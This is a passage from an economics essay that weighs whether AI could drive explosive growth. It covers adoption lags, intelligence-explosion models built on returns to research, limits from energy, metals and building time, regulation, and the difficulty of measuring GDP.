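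The economic historian Paul David, whose work Korinek and colleagues cite, explained why electricity took so long to produce large gains. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor to suit the work. That often meant putting up a new building, which few owners wanted to do while the old one was still usable.

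Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and according to Liang their contribution didn't appear there until the mid-1990s. In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) expects the same of AI and argues that the data won't show a boom until companies shift from using AI mainly to cut costs to building new things with it.

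Slow adoption can postpone explosive growth without ruling it out. Rinehart therefore goes too far in concluding that explosive growth requires adoption without any friction, where data centres get permits and businesses change their methods immediately.

### AI as staff instead of equipment

The comparison with electricity may also be a poor one. Coey observes that in software engineering AI is becoming close to a digital worker. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, but an AI agent can often start much as a new accountant does, with a login, some instructions, and the software and documents the staff already use. If so, AI could spread as fast as companies hire people, and a company could take on a thousand AI accountants as easily as one.

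Some users already hand whole tasks to AI instead of working through them with it. Korinek and colleagues cite Anthropic's data showing that this happens in about half of conversations on its website, and about three-quarters of the time when businesses connect Claude directly to their own software. But these figures cover people and businesses that have already chosen to use AI. Only 18 percent of US firms used it in late 2025, though these firms tend to be large and employ 32 percent of workers.

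Companies also have reasons to adopt AI agents slowly. They can usually judge a human accountant by qualifications, references and past employers, and it is clear who is responsible if the accountant makes a mistake. With an AI agent, the company first has to decide what it may see and spend, who checks its work and who pays for its errors. These decisions take time, but they don't require building anything physical, so decades of delay seem unlikely in ordinary office work.

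New companies could shorten the delay further by organising around AI from the start, as new factories could with electric motors. In the interview with Patel, Imas and Philip Trammell discuss how hard it might be to fit human employees into an economy run by machines. If this proves hard, the fastest companies might employ very few people, and older firms would have to do the same or lose customers.

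Moll and Imas argue that AI is different from adding a million workers to the economy. One difference is that a million people could also cook, drive and lay bricks, which AI needs robots to do. Even if offices adopted AI within a few years, the 38 percent of workers outside the cognitive occupations would see little direct automation until factories could make robots in large numbers.

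## Whether automating research would speed growth further

Binder's factories double about every year without any inventions beyond the AI and the robots. If AI also took over research, technology would improve too, and growth could keep accelerating. AI companies are already trying to automate the research that improves AI itself, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Most recent work on the question starts with this process.

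### The ideas equation

Most of this work builds on an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it as

new technology per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's research. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

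growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If λ is 1, evidence on the US economy puts β at about 3. This means that each time technology doubles, US research effort has to rise eight- or ninefold to keep technology growing at the same pace.

Machine researchers could offset this, because their number can grow with technology. If software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many of them, L doubles whenever A does. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β.

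The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, the number of times technology doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The table adapts an example from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). In the example, an AI company has done 100 researcher-years of work, and its AI now adds 10 a year using a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets those chips do more research. The percentages show how fast total research effort is growing.

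| Researcher-years so far | Added per year if r = 0.5 | Added per year if r = 1 | Added per year if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| 200 | 14 (7%) | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| 400 | 20 (5%) | 40 (10%) | 160 (40%) |
| 800 | 28 (3.5%) | 80 (10%) | 640 (80%) |

When r is 2, software quality doubles twice each time total research doubles, so the next doubling comes sooner. When r is 0.5, improvements don't keep up with the growing difficulty of research, and progress slows. r can't stay above 1 forever, because software and chips eventually reach physical limits.

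Korinek and colleagues use a return to research of about 0.35 for the economy as a whole, which is far too low for research to accelerate by itself. Forethought estimates much higher returns in the fields that matter most to AI, around 1.2 for software and 4 for chip design. It thinks there is about an even chance that progress in software alone would accelerate.

### How fast AI software could improve

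An intelligence explosion would compress years of AI progress into months or less. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, while leading AI companies employ only thousands. This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current systems.

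They then calculate how the pace would change, using returns estimated from the history of three fields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, although the plausible range for two of the fields extends well below 1. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, the ninth ends after about 17 months, and by then AI is improving more than ten times as fast as today.

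A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, as if they never got in one another's way. Setting λ to 1 and leaving r unchanged delays the tenfold speed-up to about 23 months. Lowering r to 1.07 as well has a much larger effect. The speed-up then takes more than seven years and 51 doublings of software efficiency, an increase of about two quadrillion times. Physical limits would probably stop progress long before that, so an r slightly above 1 is not enough for an intelligence explosion in practice, even though the equations show progress accelerating.

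The true return could well be lower than these estimates. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, so they could also be too low.

### Better AI and cheaper AI

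These calculations count AI researchers without accounting for their ability, but no number of first-year students could replace a leading scientist. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates more capable AI, which can do a larger share of research tasks, from more efficient AI, which does more work on each task with the same chips.

An intelligence explosion requires AI to become both cheaper and better. If AI gets cheaper but no better, the tasks that only people can do hold back research. If it gets better but no cheaper, a company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own return to research, and the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

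To estimate the return to research that makes AI better, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures the longest tasks that AI can complete at least half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work still done by people, and attributes just under half of the trend to better software. The resulting return is 3.45. The return to research that makes AI cheaper is only 1.07, because efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown almost as fast.

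Both figures are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times at random from plausible ranges, 49 percent of the draws put both returns above 1. He doesn't treat this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges come from noisy historical data. Existing estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper differ by a factor of ten, and learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

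The figure for better AI may be less reliable than it looks, because it relies on the assumption that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it. Deciding which experiment to run next might take a good researcher ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that self-sustaining acceleration begins when each improvement in AI adds enough to future research to outweigh the growing difficulty of making further improvements, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how close AI companies are to that point. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity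 by at least 15 percent for acceleration to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues examined a period starting in February 2025, during which Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The company's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

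Their threshold is as uncertain as the productivity figure. They assume that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year and that research effort grows at the same rate. They also cite an estimate of tenfold efficiency gains, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. At that level the loop might already be strong enough to sustain itself, so the comparison is weak evidence that acceleration hasn't started.

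### Limits from computing power, data and time

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. The limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the models, though it might if small experiments can show what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has the data to tell which is true.

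Some algorithmic improvements help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the computing power available for training caps the gains from better algorithms. A company with a fixed number of chips would then eventually stop making progress, however many AI researchers it had.

A shortage of data limits AI more in some subjects than in others. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. This method also suits AI research, because a computer can measure whether a change makes a model train faster. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

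Training takes time too, and the longest runs can last three months or more. The usual equations reach infinity at a finite date only because the time needed for one round of improvement, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. If every round took three months, there would be four a year, and even enormous gains in each would leave a finite result. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could shorten the rounds by improving an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one. Such delays are a strong argument against a literal infinity, but a much weaker one against several years of extremely fast progress.

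### Research that pays for itself

Scarce chips would matter less if AI raised output enough to pay for many more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of an innovation network with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research.

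Two fields can accelerate together even when neither could alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips raises the yearly amount of new progress by 0.8 percent in that field and 0.5 percent in the other. On its own, either field's growth rate would fall, because its yearly progress would rise more slowly than its level. If both fields improve by 1 percent, yearly progress in each rises by 1.3 percent, so both growth rates rise.

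Davidson and colleagues derive a general condition of this kind, in which growth becomes "explosive" if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They call growth explosive if it keeps accelerating, whatever its rate, so their condition differs from the 30 percent threshold.

The economic loop also makes growth accelerate in Erdil and Besiroglu's fully automated economy, even though the return to research there is only about a third.

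In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, where its quantities become infinite, within six years.

This result depends most on the full automation of software research and the return to that research. Because the strengths of the loops combine, a return well above 1 in software would cause acceleration with little contribution from the other loops. The 5 percent matters most if software alone falls slightly short of causing acceleration. The date also depends on how fast AI is improving at the start.

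The automation of software research is incomplete but advancing quickly. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Davidson and colleagues find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent the singularity if automation advances fast enough. It is unclear whether automation will advance that fast, because researchers have little data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

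### Why the Anthropic Institute's estimate is so small

In the Anthropic Institute's model, faster research adds well under one percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Korinek worked on both papers, so their results differ because they model different things.

The institute's model sets the research budget as a share of GDP that AI doesn't change. Research effort therefore rises only as much as GDP does, about a third in the extreme scenario. With a return of 0.35, a third more research raises the level of technology by about 10 percent, but only over decades. Korinek and colleagues keep the effect small partly because research still depends on physical tasks, such as laboratory work, which AI doesn't automate in their model.

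If research effort instead rose tenfold throughout the economy at once, and doubling the effort doubled the pace of discovery, the same equation would put technology about 20 percent above its normal path after three years. The low estimate therefore results much more from the small rise in research effort and the short time available than from the equation.

The model also cannot test recursive self-improvement, because each scenario fixes in advance how capable AI becomes. Any effect of AI on AI research is already part of that assumption. The low estimate seems reasonable for science and engineering outside AI over the next few years, but it has little bearing on how fast AI itself will improve or on growth in the 2030s.

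### From a better model to more output

AI could improve very quickly without much immediate effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that are enough for AI to improve its own algorithms from the broad abilities that other businesses need. They expect progress to accelerate first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while messier work improves more slowly. Progress could still spread if an AI built for research made a discovery such as a way for machines to learn new jobs from very few examples.

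If AI can do only computer work, the gain is at most about 48 percent of GDP on Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, even if its abilities are broad. An intelligence explosion might bring that gain sooner, but a larger gain would require machines that can also do physical work.

Businesses would then have to use the better models. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Those answers reflect experience with earlier systems, so they are better evidence of a delay than of how much a far more capable AI could eventually raise productivity.

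AI companies can keep growing during this delay because investors supply much of their money, but this can't continue indefinitely. If spending on AI started at 2 percent of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed all of world output after four years unless output also rose. Long before then, investors would need to see large returns from the rest of the economy, or growth in computing power would slow.

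New technology also has to change production. Chan and colleagues accept that even an AI better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments and supply chains for new materials take time. Faster AI research would probably affect the economy most by bringing forward the date when machines can do physical work. AI researchers might design a capable robot in months instead of years, but output would rise only as fast as factories could make the robots and other businesses could put them to work.

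## Whether energy, materials, building time and regulation would slow growth

Robot factories take time to build, and they need metals, electricity and permits. Long building times or expensive electricity would lower the growth rate from the start, while a finite resource might have little effect until the economy was many times its present size.

### Building time

Suppose every working factory starts one copy of itself each year and no factory wears out. If a copy takes a year to build, the number of factories doubles every year. If it takes two years, each new factory starts its first copy a year later, and growth settles at 62 percent a year.

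| Years to build a copy | Factories after ten years | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 100% |
| 2 | 89 | 62% |
| 3 | 28 | 47% |
| 5 | 8 | 32% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% |

Delays matter most when growth is fast. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-year wait adds about 10 percent to the cost of a factory if investors require a 5 percent annual return. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same delay means forgoing more than one doubling of output.

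The study applies this reasoning to Binder's machine sector, with equipment running day and night and all output reinvested. Each wait in the table is an average, equal to about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually and use the last ones just before construction ends.

| Average wait for buildings | Average wait for equipment | Growth over 12 months | Doubling time |
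|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 120% | 11 months |
| 6 months | 5 weeks | 93% | 13 months |
| 1 year | 5 weeks | 80% | 14 months |
| 2 years | 5 weeks | 62% | 17 months |
| 2 years | 6 months | 58% | 18 months |

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, which puts current practice near the second and third rows. Even in the bottom row, output doubles in what Binder calls "well under two years". Delays alone therefore can't keep growth in a fully automated machine sector below 30 percent a year. Delays and consumption together could, since growth in the bottom row would fall to 26 percent a year if only half the output were reinvested.

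### The build-out, starting from today's industries

Those growth rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Binder's 71-industry simulation of the transition starts from today's mix of industries. It assumes that AI can do every job from the first day, and it keeps consumption at or above its present level.

Machinery and metal production double within months, despite the early scarcity of machine tools and the rise in goods prices, because both industries are small today. Electricity production takes years to double. It is probably the best single guide to the size of the whole economy, because every industry uses electricity.

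| Assumptions | First doubling of electricity | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment used as today, no building delays | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Equipment used day and night, no building delays | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Day and night, half-year delays, half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |

The bottom row is the most realistic. It implies growth of about 17 percent a year during the first doubling and 35 percent during the second. By this measure, growth would stay below 30 percent a year for roughly four years after AI could do everything. Tearing down surplus shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most, because most shops and offices are still in use.

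Current construction plans are slower than this but already ambitious. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, describes hundreds of planned US data centres that would each draw more than 300 megawatts. Many would draw over a gigawatt, and they are often due to be finished in two or three years. If 300 of them opened within three years and drew 500 megawatts each, they would need 150 gigawatts, or about 30 percent of average US generation. Supplying them would require generation to grow by around 9 percent a year, half the pace of Binder's first doubling.

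Electric utilities have never expanded as fast for individual customers as they now plan to, and the National Center for Energy Analytics sees these plans straining supply chains, the workforce and the grid. Full automation would remove the shortage of skilled workers, but the shortage of equipment would last until factories could make more equipment.

The world's stock of robots has recently grown by about 12 percent a year, far too slowly to match Binder's simulation, which has more than 20 million robots after about four years. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. Growing from 100,000 to 20 million in four years would take nearly eight doublings, or about one every six months. Epoch AI estimates that established kinds of robot double every 10 to 16 months, which would stretch the same increase to six to ten years. It still considers output of 5 to 15 million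 humanoids a year by 2030 plausible if demand surged. Robots use much the same parts as cars, so carmakers could convert existing plants.

Advanced chips may be the hardest product to scale up. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that doubling chip production every year with current technology could be the main obstacle. Binder replied that chip-making is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so investors could compensate for long lead times by making the industry larger. But a chip plant can't open without its most specialised machine, even if that machine is a tiny share of national investment, and Binder conceded that bottlenecks of this kind might not show up in his data.

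### Metals and oil

Mining makes up about 1 percent of output. If it became five times as expensive and nothing else changed, total costs would rise by about 4 percent.

Copper is the widely used metal most likely to run short. The average ore was about 2 percent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 percent now, so miners must process four times as much rock for each tonne of copper. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would mean mining about as much copper as people have ever mined. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that doubling would raise the capital needed per tonne by 40 percent, and that a tenfold expansion would more than triple it.

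Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed five times as much capital, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 120 to 118 percent a year. This estimate is unreliable beyond a tenfold expansion, because ore with less than about 0.1 percent copper holds the metal inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and freeing it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. By then, aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, as it already has in most overhead power lines.

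The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for this kind of substitution. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land scarce and expensive. Land rents hardly rose, apparently because coal replaced firewood and other energy that came from the land. But that switch took many decades, in an economy growing by less than 2 percent a year. A machine sector that doubled annually would have to make similar switches within a few years.

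Oil would run short much sooner than metals. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Doubling the world's capital stock with current methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and expanding it fivefold would take more oil than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal far longer, but burning that much of either would severely damage the climate.

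Replacing fossil fuels would cut the maximum growth rate, at projected 2030 costs, from 120 percent a year to 65 percent with nuclear power or 57 percent with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed with a reader that four hours isn't enough, so the solar figure is too high. If people also consumed half the output, growth on solar power would be about 25 percent. Expensive clean energy is therefore a bigger obstacle to explosive growth than a shortage of metal.

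Better panels could change this. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that solar power takes 1.6 years to recoup the resources that go into it, far longer than any other industry listed, and proposes a light, flimsy panel that lasts one year instead of 25. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system could generate the energy used to make it in about ten days, and the energy supply could double in a little over two weeks. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Using it to supply about five times current world energy use would also exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, though iodine can come from seawater and other designs might avoid caesium. The calculation is good evidence that physics allows energy supply to grow much faster, but not that anyone could manufacture such a system.

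### Limits on the size of the economy

technosphere.blog's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that AI cannot cause explosive growth, because using more energy produces more waste heat and efficiency gains only encourage people to use more. The physics is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Waste heat limits how large an economy can become, and an economy can grow very fast until it gets there.

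Hein and Rudelle (2020) estimate that limit in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*. They assume growth must stop once greenhouse gases and waste heat together have warmed the planet by 7°C. Nuclear fusion and sunlight beamed from satellites add heat, but solar, wind and water power do not, because the sunlight behind them would have warmed the Earth anyway. In 2017, all human energy use directly warmed the planet by only about 0.012°C. The last column below applies 30 percent growth to their limits.

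| Scenario | Largest possible GDP (2017 = 1) | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak climate policy, no new energy source | 1.3 | 8 | 1 |
| Strong climate policy, no new energy source | 14 | 90 | 10 |
| Weak climate policy, with fusion or space solar | 1,784 | 253 | 29 |
| Strong climate policy, with fusion or space solar | 7,003 | 300 | 34 |

The first two limits come from competition for land rather than heat. Hein and Rudelle put the maximum supply from renewable sources at about six times the energy the world used in 2017, because people want most land for other purposes. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the potential of solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times current energy use, which would require covering a large part of the planet. Although the higher limit is about 500 times the lower one, energy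 use growing by 30 percent a year would reach the lower limit in seven years and the higher one in about 30.

These limits rule out a century of explosive growth on Earth, but most of them would allow a decade of it. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly consider it "unlikely" (a 10 to 33 percent chance) that inputs such as land and energy would prevent explosive growth after full automation. They note that cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land.

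### Permits, liability and institutions

Erdil and Besiroglu give regulation the same 10 to 33 percent chance of preventing explosive growth. Governments could restrict the largest AI training runs, use copyright law to withhold data, or require human supervision in places such as courts and hospitals. Strict liability could have a similar effect if it led firms to keep people in charge of decisions so that someone could answer for mistakes. Any task the law reserved for people would limit output as other weak links do.

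Rules that limit AI training would probably become less effective over time. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable AI with less computing power every year, so governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Britain had similar trouble enforcing its rules during the Industrial Revolution, when it banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament had repealed the laws by the 1840s.

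Both arguments are about keeping knowledge from spreading, and they have little bearing on stopping construction. A government might miss a small training run, but it could hardly miss a steelworks, a mine or a power station. The British example shows that one country couldn't stop others from industrialising, but it doesn't show that a country couldn't slow industry within its own borders.

Permits could slow growth without anyone intending it. Developers can apply years in advance and buy materials only after approval, so the wait needn't slow growth the way a half-finished factory does by tying up materials. But if approval takes three years and industry doubles every year, developers have to apply now for eight times as much construction as is under way today. AI could prepare and check the paperwork, but public hearings and lawsuits would be harder to speed up.

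In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond argues that today's institutions couldn't survive even a fraction of 30 percent annual growth. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China's sustained growth of around 10 percent a year as a partial precedent. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base, and compares the difference to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles an hour in the time it normally takes to reach 60. The dollar amounts support his point, since a country producing $5,000 per person adds $500 per person when it grows by 10 percent, while one producing $90,000 adds $27,000 when it grows by 30 percent.

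Much of that extra output would require land for mines, power lines and factories, and owners and neighbours could object. Hammond concludes that a forecast of explosive growth is implicitly a forecast of "massive property rights violations" and a change of regime. This seems too strong for the early years, when builders could use deserts and old industrial sites and pay owners generously. It becomes more convincing after output has doubled several times, when industry would need land that people already use.

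### Competition between countries

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the build-out but doubts that it could prevent it. If one US state banned the robots, investors would build in another. If the United States held back, China would soon have a far larger industrial base, since a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival when economies double every year. If both countries agreed to stop, they would still have to keep robots and AI out of every other country, and the temptation to build them would grow with the potential profits.

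The argument is strongest once several countries can build everything the machine sector needs, but few could at the start. A small country willing to allow the robots would probably have to import machine tools, its most advanced chips and the equipment to make those chips. The countries that controlled those supplies could slow everyone else down for some years, but only if they continued to cooperate, because by Binder's arithmetic even a small autonomous sector that keeps doubling eventually overtakes the rest of the economy.

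Competition also gives governments more reason to keep up with their rivals than to grow as fast as possible. Two rivals might both accept slower growth if each could verify the other's power stations and factories. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and hasn't stopped proliferation. But only a handful of countries have nuclear weapons, so the comparison suggests that restraint might hold in most of the world and fail in a few powerful states, which could be enough to raise world growth.

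### Choosing to grow more slowly

A society might choose slower growth, for example to protect the climate. By Binder's figures, refusing to burn fossil fuels would cut the maximum growth rate by about half, and voters might well accept that.

People might also take some of the gains as free time. If output per hour rose by 30 percent and everyone worked 23 percent fewer hours, GDP wouldn't grow. This would matter while people still did essential work, but after full automation they could stop working without reducing output. Only decisions about investment and construction would then slow growth.

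Slower growth would do little harm in one respect. A country growing at 15 percent a year would take 19 years to reach the output that one growing at 30 percent reached in ten. Its citizens would still become four times as rich in the first decade, and its courts, schools and planning offices would have nine more years to adapt. The danger is that a rival might grow faster. If the rival started at the same size and grew at 30 percent, it would produce 3.4 times as much after ten years.

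## Whether a booming machine sector would lift GDP growth to 30 percent

Binder measures growth in physical goods such as steel, electricity and machine tools, but the 30 percent threshold applies to real GDP, which also includes haircuts, rents and restaurant meals. A boom in machines alone would push GDP growth past the threshold only if machines made up a large enough share of GDP.

### How sectors add up to national growth

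Real growth is a weighted average. Each good's growth counts in proportion to its spending share, the fraction of total spending that goes on it. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the formula for consumption, and the same logic applies to GDP:

growth = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2) + …

If a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, producing 1 percent more of it adds 0.2 percent to the total.

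Suppose a machine sector doubles its output every year while everything else grows by 2 percent. If the machine sector's share of GDP is s, GDP grows by 100 × s + 2 × (1 − s) percent. Growth reaches 30 percent when the machine sector is about 29 percent of GDP.

How soon the sector gets that large depends on prices. In the table below, the sector starts at 1 percent of GDP, and machine prices stay the same relative to other prices.

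| Years since the start | Machine sector's share of GDP | GDP growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 13% | 15% |
| 5 | 23% | 24% |
| 6 | 36% | 38% |
| 8 | 69% | 69% |

GDP growth passes 30 percent a year after about five and a half years. Before then the boom is easy to miss, because GDP is still growing by only 6 percent a year when the machine sector has already quadrupled.

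Now suppose the price of machines halves each time their output doubles. The country makes twice as many machines each year but spends no more on them, so their share of GDP stays at about 1 percent. GDP grows by just under 3 percent a year, even though machine output rises a thousandfold in ten years.

Prices would probably fall more slowly than that. In Davidson and Hadshar's figures for manufacturing, costs halve after production doubles one to five times. If prices follow costs, the date when growth reaches 30 percent varies enormously across that range.

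| Machine prices halve after | Machine sector's share after ten years | Years until GDP growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| They never fall | 89% | 5.5 |
| Five doublings of output | 68% | 7 |
| Two doublings | 21% | 12 |
| One doubling | 0.8% | Never |

The early rise in machine prices that Binder expects would increase the sector's share faster and bring the date forward.

However, growth can still be high while machine prices fall if people spend a lot on machines to begin with. Suppose the price of machines falls just fast enough to keep a country's spending on them at 36 percent of its income. GDP then grows by 30 percent a year indefinitely. (The share has to be higher than 29 percent because machines made late in the year are worth less than those made at the start.) With a steady share of 13 percent, roughly what the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing,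 GDP would grow by 11 percent a year.

In the 36 percent case, GDP growth would meet the definition of explosive even though shops, restaurants and care homes produced only 2 percent more each year. GDP growth above 30 percent would therefore be poor evidence that the boom had reached consumers.

Computers have already followed something close to the falling-price path. Whelan's *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000) reports that US computer output grew by 60 percent a year from 1996 to 1998. GDP grew by 3.8 percent a year in those years, and would have grown by 3.2 percent without computers. Computers added only 0.6 percentage points to annual growth because their weight in GDP was about 1 percent.

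Guyana's oil boom did not push oil prices down much, because a small exporter can sell far more without greatly affecting the world price. Total growth passed 30 percent in 2024, so oil must have had a weight of more than a third in GDP. A small country that exported robots might grow in the same way. For the world as a whole, however, machine prices would depend on how much more people wanted to spend on machines as supply grew.

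### What GDP counts

GDP counts new machines but not the steel and electricity used up in making them, so a machine sector that sold only to itself would still add to GDP. In the earlier example of steel mills and machine factories, all 50 new machines would count, although nobody outside the two industries got anything from them. GDP would also include the ten that only replaced worn-out machines, because it doesn't subtract wear. If chips lasted three years and robots not much longer, much of the sector's output could be replacements.

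Prices would be harder to establish if one company owned the mines, the mills and the robot factories. National accounts include equipment that a company builds for its own use, but statisticians have to estimate its value because it has no sale price. If the largest machine producers rarely sold their machines, the growth rate could depend heavily on those estimates.

GDP would leave out much of the work machines did at home. It includes restaurant meals but not the work of cooking at home. If a family bought a robot cook and stopped eating out, the purchase would raise GDP once, but the lost restaurant meals would lower it every year, even if the family ate better than before.

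GDP also mostly excludes free services. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that an abundant digital good can have a price near zero and still bring immense benefits. A free AI doctor that replaced paid appointments could reduce GDP. Moll and Imas likewise warn that GDP may not fully capture what people gain from AI.

Trammell thinks these gaps could be fixed in principle. One project, GDP-B, estimates the value of free services by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up. Adding such estimates would bring GDP closer to the value people receive, but it wouldn't settle how to combine goods whose relative prices are changing fast.

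### Old prices and new prices

Statisticians need prices to add machines and meals together in GDP. Until 1996 the United States valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. Whelan shows how much the choice of base year mattered by calculating US growth in 1998 with four different ones.

| Prices used | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

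Measured at 1970 prices, US economic growth in 1998 was explosive. Computing power was extremely expensive in 1970, so valuing the computers of 1998 at 1970 prices makes them look like most of the economy. But people bought so many computers only because they had become cheap.

The Soviet Union's official statistics had the same problem. They valued output at 1926/27 prices, from before the country industrialised, and showed national income rising more than eightfold between 1928 and 1950. Western economists accepted only some of that increase, partly because it was measured at old prices.

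Statisticians now mostly use chained indexes, which link yearly growth rates together so that no single year's prices apply to the whole period. They calculate each year's growth twice, once with the previous year's prices and once with that year's own. The Fisher index, which the United States uses, multiplies the two results (as ratios) and takes the square root. When applied to prices, it closely approximates the true change in the cost of living, according to the Brookings Institution (2018).

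Chaining works well when prices change gradually. Suppose machines account for $10 of every $100 of spending. In one year their output doubles, their price halves, and nothing else changes. Growth is 10 percent at the old prices, 5 percent at the new ones and about 8 percent by the Fisher index. If output instead rises tenfold and the price falls by 90 percent, the results are much further apart:

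| Method | GDP growth |
|---|---|
| Last year's prices | 90% |
| This year's prices | 10% |
| Fisher index over the whole year | 44% |
| Chained over many very short periods | 26% |

Whether growth counts as explosive in this case depends on the statistical method. The choice of method would matter much less at Binder's pace of about one doubling a year. It would become a serious problem only with the doubling times of weeks or months that some writers expect from more advanced technology.

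Going back to measuring GDP at fixed prices wouldn't help. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) imagines that someone finds a way to make caviar very cheaply and then invents a car that runs on it. GDP at today's prices might rise enormously, though life would hardly change.

### How new goods can slow measured growth

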